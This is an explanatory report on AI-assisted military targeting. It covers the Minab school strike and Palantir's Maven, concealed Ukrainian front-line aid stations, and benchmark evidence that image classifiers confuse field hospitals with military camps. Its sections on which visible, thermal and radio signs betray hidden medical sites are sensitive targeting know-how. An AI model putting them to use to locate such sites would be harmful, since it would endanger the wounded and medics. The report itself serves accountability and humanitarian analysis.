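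The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that staff entered the school into Maven with other potential targets while it was still classified as a Guard facility, and that it came out among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven is used after the first intelligence inputs and before the later reviews. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each one fit the aims of the operation. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes.

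US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The officials said that the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, which left little chance to recheck each one. The shortage of time is only part of the explanation, because Human Rights Watch quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying in March that the operation followed months "and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets. The school had been visible in commercial images throughout that period.

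How far AI was to blame is still disputed. The officials describe an error that began with a database entry, not with a classifier mistaking a school for a barracks. In March, sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

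The officials said some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

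Both sides could be right, because software can work exactly as its contract specifies while its users assume that someone or something has checked the data. Just Security warns that a tool that imports old target codes without verifying them may give an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". This is automation bias, except that the machine's supposed judgement was only a copy of an old human one. Displaying no-strike sites on the same map as the proposed targets would not have been enough, because the map could show only the schools and clinics that someone had entered as such.

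### The missing civilian-harm review

Until 2025, teams working to reduce civilian harm might also have looked at the site. The Biden administration built up these teams after a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. They worked with commanders on target planning, checked that targets were military and helped draw up no-strike lists (Michigan Public, 2026).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these civilian-harm teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that several teams had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 staff in all, and that CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this to the lack of staff and a decision not to involve the group in planning and operations. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine.

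The officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the site. A review probably would have raised questions about the school, because reviews included mapping the civilian surroundings and a current image would have shown the playground. Reviewers could more easily have missed the clinic.

The cuts also affect how the military handles information from outsiders. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which draws on reporting by The Intercept, describes how Airwars tried to send records of civilian casualties to Southern Command, the US headquarters for Latin America. The command replied that it did not have the infrastructure to deal with them. Those records concerned past strikes, but a charity that wants to report a new clinic also needs someone in the military to receive the report. Truthout adds that military staff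 now use Maven and another AI system, AskSage, to assess the civilian environment.

### Changes after the strike

Palantir has since added a tool to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Some CENTCOM staff had thought Maven already did this. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tool had already found some anomalies.

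CENTCOM has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, mentions new open-source data on where civilians are and dozens of adjustments to Maven. AI will now check additional data on what a building is for. Some defence officials and experts still warn privately that a repeat is likely.

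The Minab school is close to the ideal case for such a tool, because years of images and web pages contradicted the military label. The clinic would have been a harder test, with a sign on Google Maps and some state media coverage as evidence. A field hospital that opened last week may have left no trace in the data. The tool would find nothing inconsistent, and staff could take this as confirmation that the target was military. The phrase "some anomalies" also does not show how many errors the tool misses.

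### The death toll and the inquiries

The death toll given by Iranian officials and state media rose from 51 pupils on the day of the strike to 168 people by 4 March, a figure that Amnesty International repeated but could not corroborate. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor lowered it to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, the pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Airwars, in an assessment updated on 8 October, counted at least 157 dead, including 123 children. Iran's mission to the United Nations still gave 168 in November, according to Tehran Times' *Iran urges world to remember children killed in Minab school strikes*. The lower figures are better supported, because the prosecutor's came from detailed investigations after the first reports and Airwars identified all 157 by name.

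On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out the strike on the school and that it was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission called the attack indiscriminate and said US forces had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The mission also said the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is a different explanation from the outdated label that officials described, though both could be true. The mission's other war-crime finding concerned a sports centre in Lamerd.

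Just Security had earlier taken the more cautious view that the failure to verify the target violated the laws of war, but that a war-crimes case was unlikely to succeed on the facts then known. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. The disagreement is partly about whether recklessness is legally enough and partly about what the commanders knew. CNN's report of ignored warnings would strengthen the case for recklessness if it is true and the warnings covered this record.

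The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. On 7 March President Trump blamed Iran (The Intercept, 2026). In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told Congress that the damage "correlated" with US strikes on the Guard's base. He also denied that US munitions had hit any of 38 other damaged schools and health facilities in Iran, a figure Airwars takes from a New York Times count of 22 schools and 17 health facilities. If the Absalan clinic is among the 17, his denial is hard to reconcile with the direct hit on its roof. After the UN finding, a White House spokeswoman said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

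The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late November, although officials said in September that it had been all but complete for several months. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that the role of AI remains unresolved while the inquiry is unpublished. On 24 November a Tehran court held the first hearing of a civil claim by victims' families against the United States, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) reports an Iranian vice-president's statement that Iran has also submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. Sputnik is a Russian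 state outlet and took the story from Iranian state television.

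## Unmarked aid stations near the front in Ukraine

Ukrainian army medics near the front work in stabilisation points, temporary medical facilities where staff keep wounded soldiers alive until someone can drive them to a surgical hospital. Unlike the clinic at Minab, which had a sign facing the road, these facilities are disguised, and the medics try to leave nothing that would identify the sites to a passing drone. An enemy who wanted to spare them would have to recognise them despite the disguise.

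### What a stabilisation point does and where it stands

*pREBOA Abroad* (Akrish, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) describes the treatment of a 38-year-old man hit by artillery fire at 2:50 in the morning. An hour later he reached a stabilisation point, where the team dressed his abdominal wound, checked the tourniquet on his severed arm and waited for transport. They could not get him to a surgical hospital, so he was driven to a second stabilisation point, which had an emergency physician but no surgical capability and only four units of blood. The physician inflated a balloon in his aorta to slow the bleeding, and he reached an operating theatre at about six. According to the paper, stabilisation points can clear an airway, drain a chest or amputate a limb, but cannot stop bleeding inside the torso.

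Other points are far better equipped. elDiarioAR's *En uno de los hospitales secretos excavados por Ucrania cerca del frente* describes an underground one where surgeons can do five operations at once. Because the same name covers both a basement with a few stretchers and an underground hospital, a classifier would have no typical appearance to learn.

The distance to the front varies as much as the equipment. The 5th Assault Brigade's point, which the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine visited, was in basements a few kilometres from the fighting. The underground hospital was about ten kilometres back. Origo's *Amputáció, pánikbetegség, vegyi sérülések* (2026), a Hungarian article based on reporting in the German newspaper Die Welt, puts another point at about 20 kilometres. The small surgical hospitals that provide the next level of care were 20 to 40 kilometres from the front, according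 to *Management of thoracoabdominal gunshot injuries by using minimally invasive surgery*, a 2024 paper on operations there.

Brigades run many of these points themselves, so medics often work among the vehicles, fuel and headquarters of a fighting unit. Frontliner's *Where lives are saved* describes the 93rd Brigade's point, which is inside a front-line town. Under the law, armies should keep medical units away from military objectives "whenever possible", but moving a point further back makes the wounded travel further under drone surveillance.

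There is little documentation of how often stabilisation points move. In Весь Харьков's *Стабпункт 113-ї бригади*, a surgeon with the 113th Territorial Defence Brigade said that Russian glide bombs, which aircraft release from a distance, had destroyed the brigade's previous point. The medics set up again elsewhere. The new area was quiet at first, but the front came closer, and Russian forces began hitting ordinary houses nearby. Because the bombing forced the move, there was no timetable to enter in a database beforehand. A team can leave a basement in a night, but a buried hospital has to stay in place, so an observer has months to find it.

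### Why medics leave off the emblem

In the Chatham House paper *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, Gillard (2026) gives two reasons why armed forces leave medical sites unmarked. A red cross on a roof may reveal a camouflaged combat unit next to it. In some recent wars, armies and medical organisations have also come to fear that the emblem attracts fire.

Ukrainian medics express the second fear openly. A senior paramedic with the 154th Brigade told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that medical transport had become a priority target for Russian drone operators, and that "the Russians are actively destroying the red cross". In Censor.NET's *Syrskyi*, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, accused Russia of striking stabilisation points and evacuation vehicles and said front-line medical units were moving underground as a result.

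Shared equipment may be a third reason. Ukrainian brigades use unmanned ground vehicles, small remote-controlled carriers, to bring supplies forward and take casualties back. Only vehicles assigned exclusively to medical work may show the emblem. A carrier that took ammunition forward could display it only on the way back, and only if it was assigned exclusively to medical work for that trip.

It is unclear how many stabilisation points go unmarked. Some vehicles still carry the emblem. The Ukrainian Red Cross reports that volunteers parked one in Vilniansk, in the Zaporizhzhia region, to treat people after a Russian attack, and that a first-person view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by live video from its camera, then hit the vehicle directly. The emblem did not protect the vehicle, but the report leaves open whether the pilot saw the emblem, ignored it or chose the vehicle because of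 it.

Many medics now rely on soil and timber for the protection that the emblem was supposed to give. The doctor in charge of the underground hospital told elDiarioAR that a Grad rocket had landed on top of one of its operating theatres and broken only the doors. Civilian hospitals want similar shelter. In *Health system response and recovery in Ukraine after 3 years of war*, an interview study published in 2026, a respondent from the Kherson region asked for stronger shelters or for basements that could hold all staff and patients.

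Some civilian clinics stand in the open but are still hard to identify. *Research reports from Ukraine's frontline* (Bury, Leahy and colleagues, 2026) describes a charity that replaces destroyed or inaccessible clinics with medical modules in 20-foot transport containers. From above, an unmarked module could be mistaken for freight, and armies store and move a great deal in containers of that size.

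### What an observer can still detect

From outside the underground hospital, elDiarioAR's reporter could see only a sloping track about 40 metres long, which ambulances drove down at speed. A plastic curtain at the bottom keeps small drones out. The ambulances are still visible even though the building is hidden, and their arrivals follow a pattern. The Kyiv Independent reports that arrivals at stabilisation points across Ukraine usually peak at sunset, because moving the wounded in daylight is so dangerous. At the stabilisation point Origo described, staff treated eleven badly wounded soldiers in a single night, which could mean several vehicles arriving at one address.

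A headquarters in a basement has similar needs and produces similar signs.

| What an observer detects | Likely cause at a stabilisation point | Likely cause at a command post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles arriving after dark | Crews bringing in the wounded | Officers, couriers and relief shifts |
| A running generator | Power for lights, monitors and X-ray equipment | Power for computers, screens and radios |
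| Warm air from a cellar or dugout | Heating for patients | Heating for staff |
| Radio traffic | Calls about casualties and transport | Orders and reports |
| Cameras and netting outside | Staff watching for drones | Staff watching for drones |

The article *Building a resilient battlefield medical system for future high-tech warfare* warns that large field hospitals have "distinct electronic signatures". An enemy can use these signals to locate a site, but cannot tell who is using it from a cluster of transmitters beside a generator. An analyst who expects to find command posts near the front, and has never seen a labelled example of a stabilisation point, will probably label such a site a command post.

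Stretchers are the clearest of the few signs that a site is medical. The direction of traffic is another, since the wounded arrive from the front and leave for the rear, although troops coming off duty take the same route. At the underground hospital, ambulances unload inside a covered passage, so a drone pilot cannot see the stretchers. The cover protects patients from deliberate attack, but it also hides the best evidence from a pilot who would hold fire on a medical site.

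Intercepted radio conversations can reveal a medical purpose that camera footage leaves unclear. In The Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine's drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive*, a medic with the call sign Winnie says that Russian troops monitor Ukrainian radio and send a swarm of drones when they hear the word "evacuation". If he is right, the Russians recognise the medical purpose and attack anyway, so better recognition would not prevent these attacks. But he is one medic inferring what the Russians hear and why they react. The article also gives a military motive that does not depend on the emblem or on medical work, namely that soldiers carrying a comrade are slow and one drone can hit several of them.

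Sometimes the same site has both medical and military uses. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine buils 6-kilometer tunnel under Russia's drone kill zone*, reports that army engineers in the Donetsk region have dug a tunnel almost six kilometres long for troops, supplies and the wounded. Even a perfect classifier could not correctly label this tunnel medical, because a route that also carries troops to the front isn't legally a medical facility and is very likely a military objective. The wounded inside are still individually protected. Gillard says an attacker must count expected deaths among the wounded when judging whether an attack would be proportionate.

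### The law on concealing the emblem

A medical unit that hides its emblem keeps its protection, because hiding is not in itself an act harmful to the enemy, which could forfeit that protection. Article 39 of the First Geneva Convention, reprinted in the ICRC's *Emblem*, requires the army medical service to display the emblem, but "under the direction of the competent military authority". Commanders therefore decide whether to show it, and some armies have rules on who may make that decision. NATO's *Orders for the Camouflage of the Red Cross and Red Crescent* (1998), an agreement since replaced by a later edition, set out who could order the emblem camouflaged on medical facilities on land. Ukraine is not a NATO member, but the agreement is evidence that concealment is an ordinary military practice.

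Concealing an aid station mainly affects how the law judges whoever attacks it. A drone crew that recognises a stabilisation point by its stretchers must not attack it without a lawful ground, even if it displays no emblem. Such an attack is unlawful and probably a war crime.

A crew that does not know a building is an aid station must still have made every feasible check, because Russia and Ukraine have both joined Additional Protocol I. Suppose a crew watches a house for ten minutes, sees two vans and a generator, and bombs it, although another drone had filmed stretchers there the night before. If checking that film was feasible, the crew or its commanders broke the duty to verify, even though they honestly believed they were bombing a headquarters. Whether this is also a crime is less certain, as the disagreement over Minab showed.

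If the medics hid so well that no feasible check would have revealed the patients, the attacker may not have broken any rule. The stabilisation point was still a protected object, but in practice its protection depended on what the attacker could have found out.

### Drones with machine vision

Most public accounts of attacks on Ukrainian medics involve drones flown by people. The paramedic who spoke to RFE/RL blamed the drone operators. Glide bombs destroyed the 113th Brigade's medical point, and the account does not explain how Russian forces chose it. None of these accounts establishes that an autonomous weapon selected a medical site or vehicle.

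Some drones on this front have the "last mile" autonomy that Wood and colleagues describe. When the link is lost, the software can stay on course by following a patch of the image from frame to frame without classifying it, so it would follow an ambulance as readily as a truck. The pilot chooses the target before the link is lost and cannot correct that choice afterwards, even if a stretcher comes into view a second later.

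Little is publicly known about what Russian developers have trained target-finding software to recognise, or whether any system has a category for ambulances or for the emblem. Even a well-trained detector would struggle with the vehicles that Ukrainian medics use. elDiarioAR's reporter saw injured men climb out of an armoured van. Earlier, a rescue team had sent an unmanned ground vehicle with urgent medical supplies to a wounded drone pilot, and a Russian drone hit it on the way. A program could have correctly labelled it "unmanned ground vehicle" without identifying the medical supplies it carried.

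### When recognition brings danger

Ukrainian medics hide because they believe Russia attacks medical care on purpose, and considerable evidence supports this belief. MSF cites 2,811 attacks on health care that the World Health Organization documented between February 2022 and the end of 2025. MSF itself recorded more than 20 attacks on facilities connected with its work, and had to abandon seven ambulance bases. It calls the attacks "too consistent, too frequent, and too precise to be incidental".

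The total of 2,811 measures the scale of the attacks but not the attackers' intentions. MSF's stronger argument for intent is the pattern of repeated strikes on the same hospitals and precision drones aimed at ambulances. This argument is persuasive for a large hospital that has been on maps for decades, but weaker for an aid station in an unmarked cellar. An accurate hit there could be either a deliberate attack on medics or a mistaken attack on a supposed command post, and only Russian records could settle which.

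A medic choosing a site cannot wait for those records. Marking the roof would lower the risk from a crew that wants to obey the law but raise it from one that is hunting for hospitals, so the choice depends on which crew the medic expects. Gillard recommends that armed forces map medical facilities where they plan to operate, keep the map current and put the sites on a no-strike list. Russian forces could map a hidden stabilisation point only if they found it or were told where it was, and few Ukrainian brigades would give them the coordinates. A hostile army could also use a software-readable emblem or a shared register of locations to find patients.

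Concealing an aid station also makes it more likely to be attacked by mistake, and each strike on an unmarked site gives other medics another reason to hide. Russian forces that learn of medical points in houses may grow suspicious of every house with a generator, including those where only civilians live. Concealment also gives a deliberate attacker an excuse, because a commander who knew about the patients can claim that nobody could have known. Marking the site or reporting its position would make that claim much harder to sustain in court, but it would put the medics in more immediate danger.

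## What image-recognition tests show about tents, hospitals and bases

Medics in Ukraine hide their aid stations, but a field hospital in tents often stands in the open, where satellites and drones can photograph it. No public test seems to have measured how well software can recognise that such tents hold patients. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on permanent hospitals, military bases and refugee shelters, nearly all of which used civilian satellite images. Armed forces may have better classifiers and sharper images, so these experiments can show which distinctions are difficult but not how well a particular military system would make them.

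### What each sensor records

The detail in an ordinary aerial or satellite photograph depends on how much ground each pixel covers. *Humanitarian applications of machine learning with remote-sensing data* (Quinn, Nyhan and colleagues, 2018) explains that images with pixels of a metre or less generally show buildings and vehicles. Individual people are visible from drones but not usually from satellites, although their shadows may be. With half-metre pixels, a shelter three metres across is six pixels wide, and a surgical tent of 6 by 12 metres would measure 12 by 24 pixels. That is enough to show the tent's outline and colour but not a stretcher at the door. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images are free, have pixels of ten metres at best, so the same tent would not fill one.

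Near-infrared sensors also record reflected sunlight and help to separate green fabric from real vegetation. Thermal infrared cameras record the heat that objects give off, so they work at night. They would pick up warm engines and heated tents, but, as with the heated cellars in Ukraine, the warmth would not show whether patients or soldiers were inside. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article about a United Nations study, describes a hypothetical infrared sensor that misidentifies the heat of several clustered radiators as people. If that error never came up in testing, soldiers would have no reason to suspect it. The heating in a hospital ward could cause the same error.

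Radar sends out microwaves and records the echoes, which works in darkness and through cloud. Metal gives strong echoes, especially where flat surfaces meet at right angles, while dry canvas lets much of the signal through. A radar image of a field hospital would probably show its containers, vehicles and generators more clearly than its wards, and a supply depot has all three. (These are expectations from how the sensors work, not measurements of real hospitals.)

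The rest of the site is just as ambiguous. Tented hospitals and battalions both need fences, water tanks, fuel, aerials and parking. An army hospital may even use the same model of tent as the barracks next door. Whether a helicopter pad seems meant for casualties or for visiting officers depends on whether one already believes the site is a hospital or a headquarters.

Nearly everything that makes a tented site a hospital happens under canvas. Movement outside, such as ambulance traffic at Ukrainian stabilisation points, is still visible, but a single image cannot show it. Images taken over time can provide medical information. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) describes studies that tracked influenza and COVID-19 outbreaks through satellite images of hospital car parks. But the researchers already knew which car parks belonged to hospitals, and a busy car park at an unidentified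 site could belong to almost any kind of facility.

### Hospitals and bases in the Functional Map of the World

The best-known public test that includes both hospitals and military sites is *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017). It is now old, but it gives separate scores for each. Its dataset, fMoW, contains more than a million satellite images and was released with funding from a research agency of the US intelligence services. The images cover 62 categories of building and land use, plus a "false detection" category for content that fits none of the others.

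To build the dataset, the team took likely locations from maps made by volunteers. Paid and volunteer annotators then confirmed that the object was visible and drew a box around it. The classifier received the box and only had to name what was in it. In a real search, the classifier would also have to find the object, which is harder.

Christie and colleagues scored each category with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines two measures. Precision is the share of the classifier's "hospital" labels that are right, and recall is the share of real hospitals that it labels as hospitals. F1 is their harmonic mean:

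F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One classifier received only the images, and another received the images together with details such as the map zone, the date, the sun's angle and the size of the box. A third program received only these details.

| Category | Details only | Images only | Images and details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Military facility | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
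| Construction site | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Helipad | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Wind farm | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Hospitals were among the hardest categories to recognise, with an F1 score of 0.46 against an average of 0.68 across the 62 categories for images alone. An F1 of 0.46 means that precision and recall cannot both have been above 0.46. These hospitals were mostly permanent buildings, with car parks and ambulance bays that stay in place for decades. The classifier was good at finding helicopter pads, but finding a pad does not show who it belongs to.

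The program given no image still scored 0.43 on military facilities, because it could often recognise a base from facts such as the box's location and size. Christie and colleagues included it partly to measure bias in the dataset. In a region where the training data had many bases, a classifier that has learned these patterns may tend to label any large compound as military, including a field hospital beside a base. The scores do not show how often the classifier actually mistook a hospital for a base, because F1 counts errors without recording which wrong label the classifier chose.

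The images also cover too long a period to suit a temporary site. On average, the earliest and latest images of the same place are 3.8 years apart, and the images-only classifier adds up its results over all the images of a place. If a hospital stood in a field for two months, probably at most one or two images would show it, and the images of the empty field could outweigh them.

#### New years and new regions

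Christie and colleagues mixed years and countries across fMoW's training and test images. In a new war, a classifier has to work on later images, often from a country that was rare in its training data. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for this kind of change, split fMoW by date, with 76,863 training images from 2002 to 2013 and 22,108 test images from 2016 to 2018. Researchers still use this split, for instance in *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026).

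The accuracy of a specially trained version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, fell from 0.74 on images from the training years to 0.49 on the later set, according to figures cited in *Good at captioning, bad at counting* (Zhang and Wang, 2024). These scores cover all the categories together. In the experiments in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), accuracy was generally lowest in Africa, the region with the second-fewest training images.

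Coverage varies even more between individual countries. Christie and colleagues count 18,750 image sequences in fMoW from the United States, 1,735 from Ukraine, 701 from Yemen and 35 from Afghanistan. Because the dataset has 62 categories, a classifier is very unlikely to have learned what an Afghan hospital looks like from those 35 sequences.

### Newer models on overhead images

Vision-language models accept an image and a written question, so they don't need training on a fixed list of categories. Zhang and Wang tested an early one, OpenAI's GPT-4V, by asking it a multiple-choice question about each image in a sample from fMoW. It chose the right category 19 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for guessing. It recognised one of 35 hospitals and one of 52 military facilities. When it answered "hospital", it was right about one time in four.

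The model often labelled schools, offices, places of worship and car parks as blocks of flats, which Zhang and Wang explain by the housing that commonly surrounds them. A hospital beside a base would have military surroundings instead. GPT-4V reached 73 per cent on a different dataset with very sharp images and clearly separated categories, so fMoW's blurry category boundaries were part of the problem. Scores from 2024 are a poor guide to what today's far stronger general models could do.

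Later research has improved the scores, but models still have difficulty with lookalikes. In *GeoVision Labeler* (2025), one model describes a satellite image in words and a language model picks a category from the description. Giving the describing model the full list of 45 categories usually lowered accuracy, in one pair of models from 0.476 to 0.272. Grouping categories into broader ones raised accuracy, but a broad category such as "tented camp" would not separate a hospital from a barracks. *DOFA-CLIP* (2025) reports that its model mostly confused categories that people would also struggle to tell apart, or that mean nearly the same thing, such as a mine and a quarry.

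The most recent of these tests, *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026), uses radar and optical images of 18,756 sites such as airports, substations and data centres. Each image covers a square 600 metres wide, with ten-metre pixels. The test compares several foundation models, which are large networks first trained on huge collections of images and then adapted to a task. The best one reached an average F1 of 57.9 per cent, against 39.2 per cent for a smaller network without that initial training. Airports scored 85.3 per cent, while many power-sector categories scored between 27.5 and 46.2 per cent.

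Guthrie and colleagues did not include a medical or military category, but they had to drop waterworks from their results because designs vary so much between regions that the sites have no consistent appearance at the image resolution used. Temporary hospitals, which can be anything from a row of tents to a school hall, would very likely cause the same problem.

### Detecting tents in refugee settlements

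Software is much better at finding tents than at identifying what they are used for. Quinn and colleagues hand-traced the outlines of 87,137 structures in images of 13 refugee settlements in South Sudan, Iraq and Nigeria (one site appears twice, three years apart). They trained a detector on twelve settlements and tested it on the thirteenth, repeating this until each had been the test case. This simulates receiving images of a camp nobody has mapped.

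Quinn and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises the share of detections that are correct as the detector is set to find more of the structures. The mean across settlements was 0.75, but individual scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.93. The detector had trouble separating structures that were very close together. Colour mattered less than one might expect, since two of the best results came from settlements with only greyscale images. When the researchers added examples from half of each new settlement to the training data, the mean rose only to 0.78, and some settlements' scores fell.

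The detector was already fast enough in 2018 to search 100 square kilometres around a base in half an hour, taking about 18 seconds per square kilometre on a single graphics processor. But its map of structures would have marked the hospital's tents in the same way as the barracks.

Researchers are still working on ways to map shelters in refugee camps. *Leveraging Segment Anything Model in Identifying Buildings within Refugee Camps* (2024) applies a general tool for outlining objects, and *Semi-supervised Shelter Mapping for WASH Accessibility Assessment in Rohingya Refugee Camps* (2025) maps shelters to assess access to water and sanitation. Aid organisations that need to count a camp's shelters already know it is a refugee camp, but an attacker looking at a group of tents near a front line doesn't already know what they are used for.

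### No category for a temporary hospital

A search of research papers found no public image dataset with a category for temporary hospitals, though armed forces or companies may hold private ones. The public datasets that do include health care treat it as a permanent use of a building. *Harnessing Massive Satellite Imagery with Efficient Masked Image Modeling* (2024) comes with a large image collection whose categories include hospital, nursing home and fire station. *AgenticCity-Bench* (2026), a collection of city data, takes its single healthcare class from OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers maintain. Buildings without a label on the map stay unlabelled in the dataset, and a tented hospital that no volunteer had drawn would count as "no building".

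The closest match dates from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the European Commission wanted satellite images of temporary medical facilities under construction. *Measuring Human and Economic Activity from Satellite Imagery to Support City-Scale Decision-Making* (Minetto, Pamplona Segundo and colleagues, 2020) proposed tracking new medical sites by detecting bulldozers, excavators, trucks and tents. That might work in a city at peace, because few other people were putting up tents that spring, but near a front line the same four objects would also appear wherever an army was building a camp.

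Minetto and colleagues' program found existing hospitals by looking up OpenStreetMap tags, without trying to recognise them, and then counted the vehicles around them. *Identifying every building's function in large-scale urban areas with multi-modality remote-sensing data* (2024), a study of Shanghai, does use images to infer what buildings are for, but it adds data on building height and night-time light, and takes its training labels from OpenStreetMap. Height and light could help to distinguish an office tower from a block of flats, but would be of little use for telling one group of tents from another.

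Human analysts depend on lists too. Researchers who counted the medical facilities damaged in Mariupol, Ukraine, during the 2022 Russian siege had satellite images with pixels of 38 to 50 centimetres, but they still began with OpenStreetMap, Google Maps, Wikimapia and a dataset from a Ukrainian health centre. They kept only the 73 facilities that appeared in at least two of these sources. At least two analysts then examined the images for damage and found it at 77 per cent of the facilities.

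This method was sensible for permanent hospitals, and the researchers did not claim they could recognise a hospital from above. It could not have included a clinic that opened in a cellar during the siege, because such a clinic was very unlikely to appear in two public databases. If trained analysts with half-metre images and plenty of time prefer to locate hospitals from a list, a classifier that has only the image faces a harder task than theirs.

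### What a classifier does with something it has never seen

Most of these classifiers are closed-set, which means that they assume every object belongs to one of their categories. The classifier computes a raw score for each category and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. A standard conversion, called softmax, gives category *i* the share

p(i) = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all categories

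Suppose a program can label an image only as "military camp", "refugee camp" or "construction site", and it gives a field hospital raw scores of 3, 1 and 1. The softmax function converts these to 79, 11 and 11 per cent. If the tents looked so unfamiliar that every score were ten points lower, at −7, −9 and −9, the percentages would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. In both cases the user sees "military camp, 79 per cent", a figure that measures only how that label compares with the other two, and all three are wrong.

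Open-set recognition is meant to fix this by letting the classifier label an object as belonging to none of its categories. *HOpenCls* (2025), a paper on images with many colour bands, reviews two main approaches. In one, the program rejects objects whose measure of familiarity falls below a threshold. The measure may be the highest percentage or the highest raw score, and a threshold on the raw score would reject the second of the two hospitals above. In the other, developers train the program with extra examples of things outside its categories, so that it learns to assign them lower confidence. The "false detection" category in fMoW resembles this second approach.

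Developers have to choose how much the program should reject. A common measure sets the threshold so that the program accepts 95 per cent of the objects it was trained to recognise, then counts how many unknown objects it wrongly accepts. *RSAJEV* (2026) uses this and other measures on overhead scenes. When its method accepted only the tenth of the images it scored as most familiar, 95.8 per cent of its labels were right, but someone else would have to examine the other nine-tenths.

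According to *MVT* (2025), open-set methods can reduce overconfident errors and pick out possible new kinds of object for people to check. For a field hospital, being flagged as unknown is much safer than being labelled a military camp. *MVT* also warns that categories in overhead images change between regions, sensors and seasons. For example, snow on a roof may make a familiar barracks look unknown.

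An open-set classifier with no "hospital" category cannot label anything a hospital. It rejects only objects that look unfamiliar, and a field hospital's tents, trucks and fence may closely match the military camps in the training data. If they do, the raw score for "military camp" will be high and the program will accept that label. A hospital in a former barracks is the extreme case, because the building still looks like a barracks from above.

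Most of the tests do not cover anything as similar as the hospital and the camp. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trained a radar classifier on seven types of vehicle and tested whether it rejected three others. Programs that were better at telling the known types apart also tended to be better at rejecting the unknown ones. This is encouraging, but the hospital and the camp may differ only in who is inside, while a new type of vehicle has a different shape.

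Another safeguard is to alert the user when two categories get similar scores. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German defence company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives an invented example of a fishing boat. The boat's harpoon raises the score for "military", so the program warns the user that the classification is uncertain, and a heat map shows that the harpoon was the cause. Sentries at a hospital gate could have the same effect. But the warning depends on the program having a "civilian" category that competes with "military", so if all the available labels for a group of tents are military, the user gets no such warning.

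### Two illustrative calculations

Even a classifier with the right category would run into the fact that temporary hospitals are rare. The numbers in both examples are invented.

#### Searching a whole region

Suppose a region has 10,000 structures and 20 of them are temporary hospitals. A detector finds 90 per cent of the hospitals and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other structures.

- It finds 18 hospitals and misses 2.
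- It raises about 200 false alarms, which is 2 per cent of the other 9,980 structures.
- Of its 218 or so alarms, 18 are right, or one in twelve.

This assumption is generous compared with the fMoW scores. The same detector would look much better in a test with equal numbers of hospitals and other structures, where about 98 per cent of its alarms would be right. Hospitals are also far more common in fMoW than in a real landscape, so its scores overstate how well a detector would perform in such a search.

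Whether 200 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the alarms are used. If an analyst only has to check each location before anyone plans a strike there, the whole list takes about 18 hours at five minutes each, which is feasible in planned targeting. If each alarm automatically bans a strike, some of the 200 will be real military objectives, and commanders will soon want to switch the detector off. Developers could set the detector to raise fewer alarms, but it would then usually miss more hospitals. Quinn and colleagues considered false detections worse than misses when mapping refugee camps, because analysts needed longer to clean them up, but misses are worse for a detector meant to protect hospitals.

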